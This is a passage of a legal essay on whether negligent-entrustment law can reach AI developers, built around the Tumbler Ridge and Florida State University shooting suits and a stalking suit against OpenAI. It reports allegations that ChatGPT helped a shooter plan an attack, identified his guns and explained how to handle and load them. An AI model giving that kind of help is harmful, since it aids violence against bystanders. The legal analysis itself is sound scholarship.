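The second sign-up is harder for the plaintiffs. If OpenAI did not know about the new account, then nobody there decided to give Van Rootselaar another chance. The plaintiffs' best answer is that she used her real name. "Reason to know" covers facts that a supplier already has, and OpenAI presumably had her name on both the closed account and the new one. The parents in *Flores* wanted Enterprise to search a state database for a stranger's past, whereas Gebala can say that OpenAI only had to compare two entries in its own records. The old Wisconsin decision in *Zdunek* would help her, because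 OpenAI already had the means to check.

OpenAI could reply that comparing records is still an inquiry, which § 390 does not require. It could also argue that a matching name may belong to someone else, though that argument is weaker for a name as uncommon as Van Rootselaar's. The outcome may depend on whether a court sees the comparison as a search, which would bring the claim close to a know-your-customer duty, or as remembering whom the company has banned, which would keep it within ordinary entrustment. If she had used a false name and a new email address, the plaintiffs would almost certainly have had to argue that OpenAI should verify identities.

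Van Rootselaar's age may support a separate argument. According to Infobae, Jacqueline Scott Corley, the judge in charge of the Tumbler Ridge cases, has said that a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to a user who identified herself as a minor and reported mental-health problems. Section 390 lists youth as one reason a recipient may be likely to misuse a thing. This argument would rest on what Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT about herself, so it would not depend on the ban. But although courts know why a 12-year-old should not drive a car, they have no comparable experience of what makes a teenager unfit to use a chatbot. Van Rootselaar was also an adult by the time of the attack.

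### Failure to warn and negligent undertaking

Most public discussion of Tumbler Ridge has been about OpenAI not calling the police. That is a failure-to-warn claim, which *M.G. v. Altman* pleads separately from entrustment. The law imposes no general duty to protect others, so a plaintiff who sues for failure to warn needs an exception, such as a special relationship between the defendant and the dangerous person. An entrustment plaintiff does not need a special relationship, because she is suing over the defendant's own act of supplying the thing.

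The two claims also call for different precautions. If OpenAI had called the police in June 2025 and then let Van Rootselaar open a second account, it would have had a good answer to the warning claim but a poor one to the entrustment claim. The reverse would be true if it had told nobody but kept her off ChatGPT permanently. Similarly, the aunt in the earlier example can report her nephew to the police or refuse him the car, but doing one does not excuse her from doing the other.

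Gebala's lawyers also plead negligent undertaking, which applies when someone takes on a task to protect others, even without a duty to do so, and performs it carelessly. OpenAI had set up a system to detect violent users and a team to review them. On this theory, it ran that system badly, either by misjudging the flagged account or by failing to enforce the ban. The weak ban can therefore support both claims, but undertaking requires proof that OpenAI took on the job of protecting people like the victims, or that someone relied on it to do so, while entrustment requires proof of what OpenAI knew about the user.

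The families who sued in April also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooting. This is a much more serious accusation because it normally requires showing that the defendant knowingly helped, not just that it was careless.

British Columbia's own suit, as reporters describe it, is closer to these neighboring claims than to entrustment. On September 3, The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reported that Premier David Eby blamed the latest suits on OpenAI walking away from mediation. Eby said the province meant to join the litigation as long as it did not get in the families' way. It filed in San Francisco later that month. TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) describes the case as being about an unsafe product and negligence, with the province stressing OpenAI's failure to alert the police. The local school district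 has also sued.

A negligent entrustment claim would suit some of these plaintiffs better than others. Section 390 covers physical harm, which Gebala and the families of the dead can plainly show. Many of the 30 people who sued in September were witnesses, including students, teachers and a principal. Any who had no bodily injury would have more to prove. A government seeking to recover money it has spent would fit the section even less well.

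### Florida State University: an account nobody closed

On April 17, 2025, a student named Phoenix Ikner opened fire at Florida State University in Tallahassee, killing two people and seriously wounding five. One of the dead was Tiru Chabba, a regional vice president of the catering company Aramark, who was on campus for work. His widow sued OpenAI and Ikner in the federal court for northern Florida on May 10, 2026 (*Vandana Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, 2026).

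Joshi alleges that Ikner planned the attack over months of conversation with ChatGPT. He had obtained a Glock handgun and a Remington shotgun from his stepmother, and he uploaded photographs of guns, which ChatGPT identified. Joshi says its answers included a statement that the Glock had no safety and advice to keep his finger off the trigger until he was ready to shoot. He reached a campus parking garage at about 11 a.m. and, she believes, kept using ChatGPT there. Shortly before noon he parked beside the student union and used ChatGPT again to learn how to load and operate the shotgun. The shotgun failed to fire, so he went back to the car for the Glock and used that instead.

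These details bear on causation as well as blame. The last instructions Joshi describes concerned a weapon that did not work, so she must rely more on what ChatGPT had told Ikner earlier about the pistol, or on its role in the planning as a whole. The guns are the kind of chattel entrustment law was made for, but they came from Ikner's stepmother, whom Joshi did not name as a defendant.

The case differs from Tumbler Ridge mainly in what OpenAI allegedly knew. Joshi does not describe a ban or a second account. She alleges that Ikner's conversations, taken together, "would have led any thinking human to conclude" that he was planning to hurt people soon, which is close to the Restatement's definition of reason to know. But she also alleges that ChatGPT either failed to connect the facts in those conversations or had never been properly designed to do so, and that OpenAI should have built a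 product that sent high-risk conversations to a human reviewer. These allegations imply that no one at OpenAI had seen the conversations.

This argument supports a defective design claim well, but it is a much weaker basis for an entrustment claim. A product claim can succeed because the danger went unnoticed, but that usually defeats an entrustment claim. Joshi would have to persuade the court that a company has reason to know whatever users type into its servers, or that ChatGPT's processing of the messages counts as the company's knowledge. American rules let plaintiffs plead inconsistent alternatives, so she may argue both claims for now.

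The federal court will apply Florida law to the claim because it has the case on the ground that the parties are citizens of different states. In *Kitchen*, the K-Mart rifle case, Florida's supreme court stressed the time that the clerk had spent face to face with the buyer, Knapp. Ikner allegedly spent far longer with ChatGPT than Knapp did at the counter, and disclosed more. OpenAI can answer that the clerk was a person who could see the customer, and that K-Mart sold the gun.

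There was also no second handover in Florida, because Ikner kept using the access he already had. So Joshi would need to treat each new session as a fresh grant of permission, or rely on § 308, which covers letting someone go on using a thing under one's control. The date on which OpenAI acquired its knowledge is therefore very important. What Ikner typed in the garage on the last morning might have been a reason to cut him off, but it could not make the decision to give him access months earlier careless.

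### The stalking suit

Jay Edelson, the lead attorney for the Tumbler Ridge victims, has a second case against OpenAI in California. His firm, Edelson PC, filed *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* in San Francisco Superior Court in April 2026 on behalf of a stalking victim. The defendants are OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, three of its companies and Altman personally.

The history of the stalker's account could make this a stronger entrustment case than Tumbler Ridge. If OpenAI closed the account and then restored it, Doe would not have to argue that the company should have recognized a returning customer, because it would have been giving access back to a known user and could have checked why it closed the account. OpenAI could still argue that it had reviewed the case and found the user harmless, so the dispute would be over whether that judgment was reasonable given the information it had.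 If Doe herself had warned the company about him, she would be in a similar position to Janet Delana, who phoned a gun shop about her daughter. Doe would still need to show physical harm to come within § 390, which many stalking victims cannot do, even if they were badly frightened.

### What OpenAI has answered

On September 2, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the first seven Tumbler Ridge suits so that the plaintiffs could bring them in Canada, and by September 18 it had filed dozens of similar motions. On November 18, it asked Corley to dismiss all 41 suits, this time challenging the claims themselves.

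The September motions rely on a doctrine that lets a court decline a case when a court elsewhere is clearly better placed to hear it. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) reports OpenAI's practical argument that much of the evidence about causes is in British Columbia, as are the victims, police officers, mental-health providers and school officials, whom a California court cannot compel to testify. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, quotes OpenAI as also claiming that the province's interest "far outweighs California's generalized interest in regulating companies headquartered in the state".

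That list of witnesses is persuasive on what the police would have done with a warning, but less so on entrustment. Evidence of what the reviewers concluded in June 2025, and of how a banned user got a second account in her own name, would come from OpenAI's staff and records, and the company is headquartered in San Francisco. OpenAI's appeal to the interests of British Columbian institutions may also be weaker because the province itself chose to sue in California.

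In November OpenAI argued that therapists' duty to protect people whom a patient threatens does not apply, because neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). OpenAI was responding to Mark Stacey, the husband of one of the victims, who had invoked that duty in October. According to Infobae, OpenAI also described ChatGPT as a dynamic online service, not a fixed, tangible product, claimed First Amendment protection for its conversations, and pointed out that none of the user's messages had mentioned the school.

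None of these reported arguments is aimed specifically at entrustment, and some answer it better than others. OpenAI may be right that it had no duty to call the police and that the case fell below its threshold for doing so, but it could still have been careless in letting Van Rootselaar return. Its own description of what happened in June 2025 implies that it had a lower threshold for closing an account than for telling the authorities, and Van Rootselaar crossed the lower one. Gebala's lawyers can argue that the lower threshold is the one that matters for access, since OpenAI itself had treated what Van Rootselaar wrote as reason enough to take ChatGPT away.

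OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service, which it makes against the product-liability claims, could be a more serious obstacle to the negligent entrustment claim. If ChatGPT is not a tangible thing, it may not be a chattel either, and § 390 might not apply to it. A successful free-speech defense could defeat several of the claims at once.

OpenAI has also asked the Florida court to dismiss the claims. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, reported on November 25 that in the company's view, established law does not recognize the families' and survivors' claims. The motion concerns amended versions of several suits. In her original complaint, Joshi anticipated a different defense and argued that because ChatGPT composes its own answers, OpenAI could not use Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for what other people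 post.

### Where the cases stand

A judge deciding whether a claim is legally sound normally assumes that the alleged facts are true. OpenAI's statement that it did not know about the second account is therefore unlikely to end the entrustment claim at this stage, although it may matter a great deal to a jury. Corley must first decide where the cases should be tried, and has set a hearing on that for December 17, 2026. If she sends them to British Columbia, a Canadian court will have to decide whether anyone can entrust a chatbot to a user.

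The only significant ruling so far is about secrecy. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, complained in September that OpenAI had refused to give the province Van Rootselaar's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). That month, the province's privacy commissioner ordered the company to hand over records. In the California cases, OpenAI asked Corley to keep the full history sealed. The province and the school district replied that this would hide more than 4,000 pages containing over 29,000 messages, and proposed blacking out only the sensitive parts.

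Corley largely agreed with them on December 3. She rejected all three of OpenAI's grounds for sealing the documents: the Canadian police investigation, a federal statute on stored communications, and British Columbia's privacy rules. No Canadian authority had formally asked her to keep the documents sealed, and the press had already reported much of what was in them. She allowed the parties to black out only practical instructions for making explosives or other weapons, and one person's name in the province's complaint. The plaintiffs' complaints must go on the public record on December 8 without their other redactions. The parties have more time to settle what to remove from the exhibit containing the complete logs.

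Those logs could help or hurt the entrustment claim. They should show what information the reviewers had in June 2025, and whether Van Rootselaar's messages from the second account gave OpenAI any further sign of her intentions.

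## Can access to an AI model be "entrusted" to someone?

An entrustment claim normally involves handing over a physical object. The aunt gave her nephew a car, and K-Mart sold Knapp a rifle. Van Rootselaar typed messages into ChatGPT, which ran on computers elsewhere and sent back text. OpenAI can therefore argue that it never supplied her with a chattel, regardless of what it knew about her.

### Money, houses and information

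The cases about relatives who only paid for a car, such as Luella Wilson's, do not resolve whether the dangerous thing can be intangible, because the money still bought a car. Maine's highest court would not extend entrustment to a house, although a house is a physical object. Zipcar deals with its customers through accounts and an app, much as an AI developer does, but the harm there also involved a physical object, a car that a student member crashed.

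A plaintiff could answer that ChatGPT's users do use a physical thing, the servers that run the model. This is true, but a court may find it artificial because the servers never touch a victim, unlike the nephew's car, which broke the cyclist's leg.

Developers sometimes deliver a model on physical hardware. Ramakrishnan cites a press report that OpenAI staff, with armed guards, took the weights of the o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases. The hardware holding those weights was plainly a chattel. It would be odd if the law of entrustment covered that delivery but not access to the same model over the internet, since the recipient can do much the same harm either way.

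The harder objection is that a chatbot supplies information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a federal appeals court refused, partly on free speech grounds, to hold an encyclopedia's publisher liable in products liability or negligence for dangerously inaccurate information about mushrooms. OpenAI has made a related argument about the Florida State University shooting. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that the company told the court in October that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information. On this view, if ChatGPT told Ikner how his pistol worked, it did no more than a manual would have.

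The encyclopedia's publisher sold the same book to everyone and knew nothing about its readers. An entrustment plaintiff complains that the developer served a particular person despite what it knew about him. This difference is real but may not satisfy a judge who worries about making anyone liable for answering a factual question.

A model can also do more than inform. Ramakrishnan describes these models as able to act as speakers, tools and agents. A model acts as a speaker when it explains how to load a shotgun, and is closer to a tool when it writes a working program. Some models can now act as agents, planning and carrying out a series of steps on a computer with little supervision. Someone who directs such an agent to break into a hospital's network has used it in an ordinary sense, much as the nephew used the car. The information objection is therefore much stronger in the Florida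 case than it would be in a suit over a cyberattack that a model carried out.

### Control in place of a chattel

Section 308 avoids much of this difficulty because it requires control but doesn't require a chattel. The developer of a hosted model seems to have that control, since it decides who can use the model and can cut off access at any time.

This is more control than a gun shop has. Once Knapp had left K-Mart with the rifle, the clerk could do nothing about it. By contrast, the complaint in the stalking suit, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026), alleges that OpenAI's software shut down the stalker's account in August 2025 and that an employee restored it the next day.

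OpenAI could argue that refusing consent does not reliably stop anyone, because a banned user can open another account, as Van Rootselaar did. That argument is awkward for OpenAI because it set up the system that let her back in. It might also argue that she could have used a competitor's chatbot. That matters to whether the access caused the harm, but has little to do with who controlled ChatGPT.

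A more serious problem for plaintiffs is that § 308 applies to a defendant who "should know" of the danger, which could mean a duty to investigate. Judges may hesitate to put that duty on a service with an enormous number of users. Ramakrishnan quotes a comment in the American Law Institute's newer *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010) that calls it "troublesome" to start sending juries claims that shops failed to screen their customers. The comment recommends that judges first decide whether such claims make sense as public policy. Its example is car dealers, whom courts have excused from checking whether buyers have valid licenses.

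A court could accept that § 308 covers hosted models but limit liability to cases where the developer already had warning signs about the user. Such a ruling would keep the claim close to the car and gun cases, and is probably the most a plaintiff can expect at first.

The argument that ChatGPT is a service may even help plaintiffs show that its developer controls it. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, doubts that an AI system counts as a "product" when teams of people continually manage and service it. A developer may welcome that point in a product-liability case, but it will struggle to deny control over a system that its staff manage from day to day.

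### *Garcia* and the product rulings

Courts have mostly considered how the law should classify chatbots when hearing product-liability suits, which concern defects in the thing supplied. The leading decision is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. He had spent months talking to simulated characters on the app Character.AI. The defendants argued that the app was a service, relying on what McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) describe as the prevailing theory that software is not a product.

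On May 21, 2025, Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let the design-defect claim proceed. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, she reasoned that even if the conversations harmed the boy, they were possible only because of the alleged defects in the app's design. She therefore treated the app as a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). She also declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

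The ruling addressed whether Garcia had stated a valid claim, and no appeals court reviewed it. George Mason University (2026) notes that Conway refused in July 2025 to certify the decision for an immediate appeal, and the parties later settled. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* treats the product question as still open after Conway's ruling. That is hard to reconcile with her own words, though a later court could disagree with her. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suggests that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs "false hope".

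Courts have disagreed about whether other software is a product. Ramakrishnan cites a 2025 decision in which a Missouri appeals court treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product, and a 2023 decision in which a federal judge in California did the same for certain social-media features. Also in 2023, a California state judge held that social-media platforms were not products, but let the negligence claims against them proceed.

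Two rulings in 2026 let suits over ChatGPT proceed without deciding how the law should classify it. In February, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases, according to the National Law Review. The proceeding's title, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), describes the plaintiffs' claims, but coordinating the cases did not decide whether those claims are right. In April, federal judge Seeborg refused to dismiss a suit on behalf of a man who had killed his mother and himself after using ChatGPT. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the dispute was over whether the suit duplicated a state case about the mother's death.

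The companies still dispute that chatbots can be treated as products. Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reports that in May, in another suicide case, Google argued that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability claims. OpenAI's October motion in Florida also denied that ChatGPT can be a product.

A ruling that ChatGPT is a product would weaken the argument that software is too intangible for rules about things, but it would not establish entrustment. The cyclist's complaint is that the aunt lent her car to her nephew, even if its brakes were perfect. A ruling that ChatGPT is not a product would not end an entrustment claim either, since the California judge's social-media decision shows that negligence claims can survive such a ruling.

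Conway's distinction between an app and the ideas in it could matter more than whether the app is labeled a product. Gebala's complaint about the second account is about how OpenAI handles sign-ups and bans, which are part of the app. Joshi's complaint that ChatGPT explained guns to Ikner is much closer to "ideas or expressions". If judges apply the same distinction to entrustment, the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs will have an easier time with this element than Joshi will.

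Ramakrishnan also describes a case that products liability law handles badly. A developer gives a private party access to a powerful unreleased model, and that party evidently lacks the competence or disposition to use it safely. Effective safeguards would remove what makes the model useful, so its design is not defective, and the developer's mistake was giving that party access. He therefore counts "careless entrustments" of dangerous but sound models among the harms that negligence can cover and products liability may miss.

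Catherine Sharkey, whom he calls probably the most prominent defender of products liability for AI, argues that developers' choices about training data and testing can support a product claim. That seems right for those choices, but it is hard to see choosing a customer as part of a model's design.

### Is a general-purpose model dangerous enough?

Section 390 does not require the thing to be unusually dangerous. Most people drive cars without hurting anyone, and lending one to the nephew is careless because of his drinking. A general-purpose model can therefore qualify even if nearly everyone uses it to write emails. The plaintiff must still show that this user was likely to create an unreasonable risk of physical harm with the model, which is difficult when it adds little to what the user could do without it.

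Ramakrishnan gives two examples of useful abilities that help a criminal. In one, a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. In the other, it makes sending email so efficient that a criminal can spread malware to many more computers. He thinks it implausible to hold the developer liable just because it released the model. An entrustment plaintiff would need to show more, such as that the developer knew the beginner was learning to program in order to rob someone.

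An anonymous member of the public would have few innocent reasons to want a model that can design a new pathogen, and a single misuse could kill a great many people. A modest warning sign should therefore be enough for a careful supplier to refuse access, just as Florida's courts expect more care from someone selling a gun than from someone selling ordinary goods.

Cyber capabilities are harder to sort. Programmers routinely look for weaknesses in simple code, and finding them in sophisticated code helps both defenders and attackers. The ability to carry out a long attack on a power company without human help is far more alarming. Ramakrishnan sees no sharp conceptual line between these abilities. They differ in how much harm to expect from releasing them, which is what courts weigh in an ordinary negligence inquiry.

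This is one of his reasons for opposing strict liability, under which a developer would pay for some kinds of harm even if no one proved it was careless. Gabriel Weil, another tort scholar, favors strict liability, partly because a victim may struggle to prove that a particular careless act by the developer caused the harm. If developers produce social benefits they aren't paid for, Weil would have the government subsidize them. Ramakrishnan replies that no realistic subsidy would be precise enough. A developer that had to pay for every misuse would still have reason to refuse a risky-looking request from a user who was probably harmless.

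Negligent entrustment mostly avoids that problem. The developer can keep serving customers it has no reason to consider dangerous, and it risks liability only for the few it should have refused.

The clearest case for entrustment may be a model that a developer offers only to vetted users. Ramakrishnan notes that Anthropic withheld a model from the public after saying the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. A developer that restricts a release in this way has already decided that access is dangerous in the wrong hands, and it knows who its users are. It can hardly describe the model as an ordinary information service open to anyone.

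But careful selection also leaves fewer obviously unfit recipients. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer gives a copy of a dangerous model to a trusted outside tester, and a malicious insider there steals it. The developer would have discovered the problem if it had investigated properly, and he thinks it could be liable for negligence. It probably would not be liable under § 390, since it had no warning about the tester. The plaintiff would have to rely on the "should know" wording of § 308 or on the general duty of reasonable care.

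### Accounts and API access

A consumer account fits § 308 fairly well and § 390 less well. If a court requires a chattel, the claim fails, but if control over an activity is enough, the court can go on to consider what the developer knew about the person using the account.

Direct API access is legally similar, although it looks less like a conversation. A programmer connects his own software to the model and may send it thousands of requests without reading each answer. That makes the model easier to call a tool and harder to compare to a book. Many API customers are companies, so the developer may have a contract, a billing address and a stated purpose. These details help identify the recipient, but they do not show that the recipient is dangerous.

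Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that gives a university a copy of its model, which the university then carelessly adapts for diagnosing rare diseases. He doubts that any court would hold the developer liable for a wrong diagnosis without "some reason to suspect a propensity for negligence" on the university's part. He offers this as an argument against strict liability, but the condition he describes is very close to the test for negligent entrustment. His example also shows that carelessness can make a recipient unfit, even without criminal intent.

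### Supply through another company's app

Suppose the aunt gives her keys to her sister to pass on to the nephew. The aunt has still supplied him with the car, because § 390 covers supply "through a third person" and she knows who will be driving. If she instead lends the car to her sister, who lends it to a neighbor the aunt has never heard of, that phrase adds little to the cyclist's case against the aunt, because she had no reason to worry about the neighbor's driving.

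A developer whose model runs inside another company's app, such as a tutoring service, is usually in the second position. The tutoring business is the more natural defendant because it chose the students and may know them well. The developer's control is also imprecise, since closing the business's account to stop one dangerous student would cut off all the others.

There are two ways around this. The developer might learn about the particular end user, for example because the business reports him and asks what to do. Or the business itself might be the unfit recipient. A developer that knew a customer was reselling access to people it had already banned would resemble the hypothetical gun maker in *Hamilton* that knows its distributor supplies the illegal market.

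The plaintiff in *Garcia* also sued Google, alleging that it had contributed technology and computing infrastructure to Character.AI. Conway let her proceed on the theory that Google had made a component of a defective product and had substantially participated in integrating that component. This theory depends on a defect and on Google's involvement in the design, so it would not help someone whose only complaint is that a developer supplied a model to a careless business.

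California's supreme court has been reluctant to extend liability up the supply chain to the makers of sound components. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), it rejected both strict liability and negligence claims against the maker of a part that was not defective, partly because it doubted that manufacturers could insure against the dangers of every product that might contain their parts. Ramakrishnan thinks this concern is arguably stronger for AI models, which businesses can build into almost anything.

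### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights looks more like selling a gun than running a service, though a downloaded file does not fit easily into the category of chattel. But the developer gives up the control that makes § 308 attractive, because its consent no longer matters once the weights are public.

The main obstacle is that a developer that posts a file publicly has not chosen a recipient and usually knows nothing about whoever later downloads it.

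Membership of a group can sometimes be enough for entrustment. Section 390 names youth, so a shop that sells a rifle to a ten-year-old can be liable without knowing anything else about him, because most ten-year-olds cannot safely handle a rifle. A plaintiff could argue that the public as a whole is also a risky recipient because somebody is bound to misuse the model, but most people who download a model are harmless.

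If one person in 100,000 would use a published model to attack someone, and a million people download it, the developer should expect about ten attackers. Yet any given downloader has a 99.999 percent chance of being harmless, so it would be strange to call him "likely" to misuse the model. In *Soto*, Connecticut's supreme court rejected the argument that selling rifles to civilians was negligent entrustment because some of them would misuse the rifles.

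Ordinary negligence can take account of those ten attackers because it weighs the chance of harm against its severity and does not require a particular dangerous recipient. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), Florida's supreme court recognized that someone who possesses anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use, even without knowing who the thief would be. A developer that deliberately publishes a model able to help make a biological weapon seems at least as exposed to liability as someone who fails to secure a sample, provided the model really does give an attacker that much help.

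Ramakrishnan finds it plausible that victims should have a claim if an open model gives a malicious user targeted help with such a weapon and the developer took no care to prevent it. He is less sure what courts should do if the developer added safeguards and somebody else removed them. Choi thinks a developer has a stronger argument that the harm was unforeseeable if others retrain the model and substantially change its behavior. He also expects that some courts may find that the developer owed no duty to distant victims whom nobody could have foreseen at release.

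A court would also have to weigh the benefits of publishing weights. Independent researchers can study the model, and defenders can use it to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Ramakrishnan thinks the case for publishing will become stronger as equally dangerous models spread, because withholding one more would do less to stop attackers. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ over liability for AI misuse much as they have over gun makers' liability for mass shootings.

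Entrustment might still apply to an open model in a narrow case. If a developer trained a model to break into hospital networks and posted it on a forum that it knew criminals used to plan such attacks, the developer would have reason to expect misuse by the people who downloaded the model, even without knowing their names. If the developer instead published a general-purpose model on a public website, a victim would do better to argue that the release itself was careless.

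## When does a developer know that a user is dangerous?

A developer that hosts its model can turn a user away, but an entrustment claim also depends on what the developer knew about the user. Under § 12 of the Restatement, a defendant with "superior intelligence" must draw the inferences that someone of that intelligence would draw from the facts. A company that employs specialists in violent threats must therefore draw the conclusions those specialists would, unlike an aunt lending her car.

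### What a new account reveals

People who open a chatbot account usually supply an email address and, if they pay, a card number. The company can also see their IP address, which identifies their internet connection. Some developers now learn a little more. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI estimates from users' behavior whether they are under 18. Anthropic's privacy policy has provided for biometric identity checks on consumer accounts since July 2026, according to *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* (PPC Land, 2026).

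The company can't tell from any of this what an anonymous newcomer wants to do, so it has no reason to know that he is dangerous. The "should know" test probably doesn't help a victim either, because checking his email address and card would have revealed nothing about violence. In the closest precedent, *Phillips v. Lucky Gunner*, the parents of a cinema shooting victim lost even though the federal definition of entrustment covers what a seller "reasonably should know".

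Once a user starts typing, the developer may have more evidence of whether that user is dangerous. For example, Gold (2026) reports in *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim’s family alleges in new lawsuit* that Ikner allegedly sent ChatGPT thousands of messages before the Florida State University shooting.

### A flag that nobody has read

Employees cannot read every message, so developers use classifiers, programs that score text for signs of a rule violation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that trained reviewers then assess flagged accounts in context, because software may miss a user's intent. A user could attack someone days after the software flags the account but before anyone has reviewed it.

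Agency law determines when one person's knowledge counts as another's. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so the rule that attributes an employee's knowledge to the company does not apply to a classifier. The victim would have to argue instead that a company possesses the information its instruments record, even if nobody reads it.

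Two decisions from other areas of law suggest different answers. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), an insurer's computer reinstated a driver's lapsed policy after he had an accident. A federal appeals court held the insurer to the reinstatement, reasoning that a computer only follows the instructions of the people who program it. But in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a dispute over cryptocurrency trades that software had made at prices far from the market rate, Singapore's highest court treated the programmer's knowledge as the relevant knowledge. For a violence classifier, that approach would look to the engineers who built it, who know that it will flag some dangerous people but not who those people will be.

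The Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted for commercial dealings, contains a more practical test. An organization has notice of a fact once the information would have reached the person handling the transaction if the organization had used due diligence. Due diligence means having reasonable routines for passing on important information and following them reasonably well. Courts don't have to use this test in tort cases, but they could borrow it. A developer might then not have notice of a flag that had waited four days in a well-run queue, but probably would have notice of one that had waited two months because the company had hired too few reviewers.

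An unread flag can therefore satisfy "should know" once a reasonable time for review has passed. It may also give the company "reason to know", but that is less certain and depends on what the software flagged. A score alone from a classifier that raises many false alarms proves little, but anyone who read a stored message naming a school and a date would see the danger. No entrustment decision seems to involve an unread software flag. The closest is *Zdunek*, the Wisconsin decision about people who have good reason to inquire and don't.

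### What the reviewers conclude

The law is clearer once an employee has read the conversation. Under § 5.03 of the Restatement of Agency, a company has notice of what an employee knows or has reason to know if the fact is material to the employee's duties. Assessing violent users is a reviewer's job, so the company has notice of what the reviewer knows even if no manager hears about it. It is less clear whether the company has notice when an engineer glimpses the same message while fixing a bug.

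If trained staff judge that a user is likely to attack someone and the company keeps serving him, the victim can probably satisfy both tests. The closest precedent is *Vince v. Wilson*, because Wilson had told the salesman about the driver. *Horne* has similar facts, but a Florida statute protected the dealer.

OpenAI's reviewers consider both whether an account breaks the rules and whether the user may carry out an act of violence, so a ban alone may not mean that they judged the user dangerous.

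The judgment may also be wrong. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays an investigation by The Wall Street Journal, describes a Texas teenager who had ChatGPT role-play a shooting at his school. He uploaded a map of the building and pictures of himself holding a gun. Employees debated reporting him, but OpenAI's leaders decided against it. Employees know of no violence he has committed since. If he had attacked the school with ChatGPT's help, a court could well have found that OpenAI had reason to know he was dangerous, because the test depends on what the facts suggested at the time.

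### A banned user with a new account

When a banned user signs up again under the same name, the company may have his name in its sign-up system and the reason for the ban in its safety team's files. Perhaps no employee has seen both.

An official comment to § 5.03 treats an organization as having the collective knowledge of its employees, however it divides them into departments. The best-known decision on combining employees' knowledge is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several smaller checks at once, and the bank failed to file the reports that federal law required. The appeals court let the jury combine what different employees knew, because otherwise a company could avoid knowledge by dividing work among employees.

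Other courts have limited this idea. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), an appeals court refused to let a jury find a guilty state of mind by combining innocent facts known to different employees. That case concerned false claims for government money, under a statute that required the company to have acted knowingly. Negligence requires no guilty state of mind, so judges have less reason to resist combining records in an entrustment case.

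Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on February 26, 2026 that OpenAI already had a system for finding banned users who opened new accounts, but that it had missed Van Rootselaar's second one (O'Leary, 2026). This makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that comparing accounts would have been an extra search that the law does not require, because it already did this routinely. But a reasonable system can miss someone, and the plaintiffs would want to know what OpenAI's system compared, since it would be difficult to defend one that ignored an exact match between two names.

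A victim would have a good argument under the "should know" standard and a reasonable one under "reason to know". *Zdunek* is again the closest precedent. OpenAI's best reply is *Flores*, where the California court refused to require Enterprise to look into a customer's past.

### A warning from someone else

If a relative tells a developer that a particular user is planning an attack, *Delana* is the obvious precedent. A specific, believable warning gives the developer reason to know that the user is dangerous, and it also easily satisfies "should know".

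Delana spoke to the man who later made the sale, but a warning to a developer may arrive in a general support inbox. Section 5.03 would still attribute the warning to the company if handling such reports is part of the support worker's job. The sender may also know the user's name but not his account, so the developer would have to look for it.

A trademark case, *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), shows how specific a warning may need to be. Under trademark law, a business can be liable for continuing to supply someone it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing a trademark. eBay knew that people were selling counterfeit Tiffany jewelry on its site, but the court held that it could be liable only if it knew which listings were fake. eBay removed those listings when Tiffany reported them. By the same reasoning, a warning that identifies a ChatGPT user would help a later victim's case far more than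 a complaint that people plan attacks with chatbots.

A developer warned about a user can often read that user's conversations before deciding what to do, while a gun shop has little way to check whether a warning about a customer is false.

### When companies call the police

A company that reports a user to the police also creates strong evidence that it thought he was dangerous. OpenAI says it reports users when their conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. O'Leary wrote that the company had made its criteria more flexible, so that a user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, it would have referred Van Rootselaar's first account to the police.

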